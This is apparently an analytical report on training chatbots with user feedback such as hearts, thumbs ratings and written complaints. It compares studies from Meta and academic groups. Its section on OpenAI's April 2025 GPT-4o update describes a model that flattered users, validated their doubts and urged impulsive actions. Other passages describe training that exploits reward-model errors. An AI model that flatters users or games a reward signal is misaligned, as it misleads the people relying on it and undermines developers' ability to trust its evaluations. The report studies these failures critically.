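The heart model was very good at predicting which versions of the chatbot would receive more hearts. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions, none trained on hearts, and used the heart model to score their responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rates that Meta had measured in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but the correlation is strong even at the low end.

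The model made many mistakes on single responses, but averaging 10,000 scores cancels much of that noise. Using the same prompts for every version also keeps differences in topic from affecting the comparison. Meta could therefore use the average score to screen out a version that users would like less, before showing it to anyone.

The predictions were less accurate for the versions trained on hearts. The heart model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Training may have exploited errors in the heart model, but the margins of error on the A/B results are wide enough to include both predictions.

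The 0.95 correlation compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, so it doesn't show that the heart model measures quality. Ten versions that differed only in cheerfulness could produce the same correlation. Han and colleagues recommend using the score alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone. A better test of quality would be to have experts rate the ten versions' responses and check whether their ratings also follow the heart scores.

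### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on thumbs is OpenAI's update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

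The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, and the flattering answer scores two points higher on thumbs. If thumbs have 10% of the weight, the honest answer leads by

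0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points.

Training starts to favour flattery when thumbs ratings reach a third of the weight. At 40%, the less flattering answer trails by 0.2 points. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights it gives each kind of label.

OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the sycophancy in this episode. It hasn't published results for the same update without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the thumbs caused. It also doesn't say whether the primary reward came from curated labels, so the episode doesn't prove that curated labels are better than thumbs. OpenAI still calls the thumbs signal "often useful", because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

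OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

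The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting differs from OpenAI's account in two ways. According to the summary, a version called "HH" did best in the A/B tests because users came back more often, so the problem may not have been specific to thumbs. The team responsible for the model's tone had also reportedly warned that HH was too sycophantic, whereas OpenAI says that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing.

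### What developers have said since

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models to behave, so the thumbs reward in the April update was probably a new use of a signal it already relied on.

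OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company has "changed how we use feedback" but doesn't explain how. It also says OpenAI is getting better at measuring whether ChatGPT is useful in the long run, and it mentions users returning daily, weekly or monthly as one sign of usefulness. If the reporting about HH is right, that measure would have favoured the sycophantic version.

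OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. This suggests the problem is at least partly fixable, but doesn't show whether OpenAI removed the thumbs reward, reduced its weight or balanced it with something else.

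Meta's *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, covers the models behind the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward for these models comes from paid annotators' preferences. In a small study, a model that predicted thumbs up gave similar results to the reward model based on annotators' preferences when comparing versions of the chatbot. The Meta team still considered models of users' reactions unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

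The team gives several reasons. Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the full answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs scores long answers above useful clarifying questions. Like hearts, thumbs up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down also differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict thumbs fairly well just by recognizing the type. It can also do so by detecting the user's mood in earlier turns. Neither shortcut helps it choose between two responses to the same message.

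Meta uses predicted thumbs ratings only to help rank candidate responses, and the best candidates become training examples. This gives the chat model less opportunity to exploit errors in these predictions than reinforcement learning would, because the system ranks a fixed set of candidates instead of repeatedly adjusting the model to raise its score.

Models trained on annotators' preferences can also go wrong. Meta's preference model for user conversations rated version 12 of the chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second preference model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the A/B test, though engagement is not the same as quality. The team concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the first model, and it now tries to keep such win rates below 65%. But it also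 cites this failure as a reason not to optimize user signals directly, so those signals may have played some part.

### The dispute over written feedback

Researchers outside these companies have mostly studied complaints and praise in users' messages, because public collections of conversations contain few thumbs ratings. They disagree about whether this written feedback improves models.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (July 2025) found mixed results. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find responses that users had complained about in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The same model then wrote two kinds of replacement: one from scratch, using only the original request, and one that also took the complaint into account. They trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short two-part questions,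 and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench:

| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, using complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, using complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

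Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the easier test and hurt in all four on the harder one, WildBench. The researchers suggest that this kind of training teaches models to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request closely. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report and then complains that it should have been in bullet points. The model learns to answer summary requests with bullet points, although the next user may want a paragraph. WildBench questions tend to have clear instructions, so guessing is more likely to hurt there.

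In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that written feedback is useful but that the usual tests fail to detect the benefit. After removing complaints that seemed to reflect only one user's taste, they took 1,000 real complaints and had a large and a small model revise the responses with and without the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But as the previous section described, a language-model judge often preferred a revision that hadn't fixed the problem, apparently because of changes in style.

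The evidence from real complaints is weaker than these figures suggest. A language model judged whether each revision had fixed the issue, and its judgements barely matched those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, from only 63 cases). On responses with deliberately planted errors, kappa was 0.81. The test's design also favours feedback, because it measures whether a revision addresses the complaint, and one of the two revisions comes from a model that has read the complaint.

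The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model repair a particular response, without training any models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested whether the repaired responses make good training examples for serving future users, and it didn't first remove complaints about personal taste. A complaint could easily help a model repair one response without making that response a good training example. A biased judge might explain some of the losses on WildBench, but probably not Mistral's drop of 20 points.

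*WildReward* (February 2026) offers more positive evidence about training. Its reward model learned only from users' follow-up messages. Researchers usually test reward models on pairs of responses where one is known to be better. On one such test, designed to penalize a preference for style over substance, the larger version of WildReward beat all eight conventional reward models it was compared with, but seven of the eight beat it on RewardBench, a widely used general test. WildReward also started from a newer language model than many of those models did, so neither result isolates the effect of the labels.

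A few bad labels may have a large effect. WildReward corrected 572 cases, about 0.3% of its data, in which users had complained about a proper refusal. After the correction, the smaller version of the model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal for only 72.0% of harmless requests, down from 97.0%. Either safety judgements are extremely sensitive to a few labels or the results vary a lot between training runs. Training on thumbs ratings is likely to cause similar problems, since users also press thumbs down on proper refusals.

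### What a bare thumb leaves out

A user who asks for a travel budget and then replies "the hotel prices are in dollars, I need euros" has identified the fault and how to fix it. A developer can have a model correct the prices, then train on the original and corrected budgets as a pair that differs in little else. A thumbs down on the same budget doesn't show whether the problem was the currency, the hotels or the total. Training that makes the whole response less likely also discourages the parts that were right.

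Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much this missing detail matters when a model revises a response. In their test with planted errors, they varied what they told the model that had to fix them:

| Feedback | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

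Saying only that a response had a problem, the closest equivalent to a thumbs down, gave slightly more than a third of the benefit of full instructions for the large model and about a third for the small one. Real thumbs-down ratings would probably help less, because every response in this test contained an error, while crowdworkers called about half of BlenderBot's disliked messages good.

In training, a large number of thumbs ratings can make up for some of the missing detail. If budgets in dollars get far more thumbs down than budgets in euros, a reward model can learn to score budgets in dollars lower without any user explaining the problem. This works only for faults that are common enough to form a pattern and don't always occur alongside something else users dislike.

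*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* includes a test that is closer to training on thumbs. The researchers reduced each written comment to praise or complaint, then trained models with KTO. This method makes praised responses more likely and criticized ones less likely, and it doesn't require pairs of responses to compare. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection of conversations and to 24.3 with the other. Mistral improved on MT-Bench with both collections but clearly improved on WildBench with only one.

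These results may understate how informative thumbs are, because GPT-4o-mini had to decide which messages were praise and which were complaints, a step that thumbs don't need. When it sorted every message in a set of conversations into praise, complaint or neither, it matched the researchers' own labels only 55% of the time. But the researchers found that users sometimes praised a model for complying with a harmful request, and thumbs up would have the same problem.

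### Training on equal numbers of labels

No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical models on equal numbers of thumbs ratings and curated labels. Comparing Meta's heart and helpfulness models can't show the effect of label type alone, because the models differed in size (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and learned from different conversations. But several smaller experiments each isolate one difference between the two kinds of label.

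Han and colleagues compared pointwise labels with pairs using Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness preferences. They kept one response at random from each pair and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at predicting annotators' preferences than one trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank with more data and was marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This suggests that the pointwise format isn't the main weakness of thumbs ratings. But the labels came from annotators, so the test doesn't capture the effects of users having different thresholds for a thumbs-up or choosing which responses to rate.

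*CharacterFlywheel* tested how noise in preference labels affects reward models. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, and Meta trained one reward model on only the unanimous pairs and another on all pairs, using one annotator's label chosen at random. On unanimous test pairs, the two models were almost equally accurate (70.9% and 71.0%), compared with 66.8% before training. On randomly chosen single labels, they scored 59.0% and 60.2%, compared with 59.0% before training, so most of the improvement did not show up. Noisy labels can therefore be good enough for training even when they are too noisy for evaluation. Meta warns that this may not hold for tasks that depend on factual accuracy.

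*WildReward* tested how the number of people giving feedback affects reward models. Among models trained on datasets of equal size, those whose data came from ten times as many users did consistently better. If the same is true of thumbs ratings, a large and varied group of raters would have an advantage over a small team of annotators.

A full comparison would need several sets of labels, each differing from the next in one main respect:

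| Training set | What people judge | Who judges | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Responses that users chose to rate | Users | Thumb up or down |
| B | The same responses as in A | Annotators | Good or bad |
| C | One response from each pair in D | Annotators | Good or bad |
| D | Pairs of responses from randomly chosen turns | Annotators | Which is better |
| E | The same pairs as in D | Users | Which is better |

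Comparing the models trained on A and B would show the effect of who judges. Comparing B with C would show the effect of users choosing what to rate, and comparing C with D would show the effect of using pairs. Cai and Li propose collecting data like set E, and comparing E with D would show whether users judge better when they see two responses. D and E can include only pairs that users agreed to judge, so some selection would remain.

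Each set should contain the same number of labels, perhaps 20,000, and the developer should train on each from the same starting model, with the same settings, and repeat each run several times. The labels should also come from the same period, because a reward model trained on older labels could perform worse simply because of their age. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model trained on comparisons up to November 2024 was 61.9% accurate on the next batch, collected in December, while a model trained with that batch included reached 74.2%.

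Because thumbs cost almost nothing to collect, the developer should also train on ten and a hundred times as many. If 200,000 thumbs produce as good a model as 20,000 annotations, ten thumbs are worth one annotation for that purpose. This estimate doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the exchange rate in the previous section. If the model stops improving before it matches the one trained on annotations, the thumbs are probably teaching it something different, and more of them won't help. The developer should also try several reward weights, since the side effects in Meta's experiment grew with the weight on hearts.

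The evaluation must not favour either kind of label. A model trained on thumbs has an advantage if the test counts thumbs, as does a model trained on annotations if annotators judge it under the guidelines used to label its training data. Both users and new experts should therefore compare the models without knowing which is which. Separate tests should cover factual accuracy and sycophancy, and users should report a week later whether the model's advice worked. About 2,200 comparisons for each pair of models would give an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 53% instead of 50%.

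Few organizations could run the whole experiment. If users rate 0.1% of turns, a product with 10,000 turns a day would need more than five years to collect 20,000 thumbs, while ChatGPT would have needed about 11 minutes at its June 2025 traffic. Xu and colleagues' BlenderBot data would be enough for a small comparison of A and B, since about 9,600 of its messages have both a thumb and a majority label from three crowdworkers.
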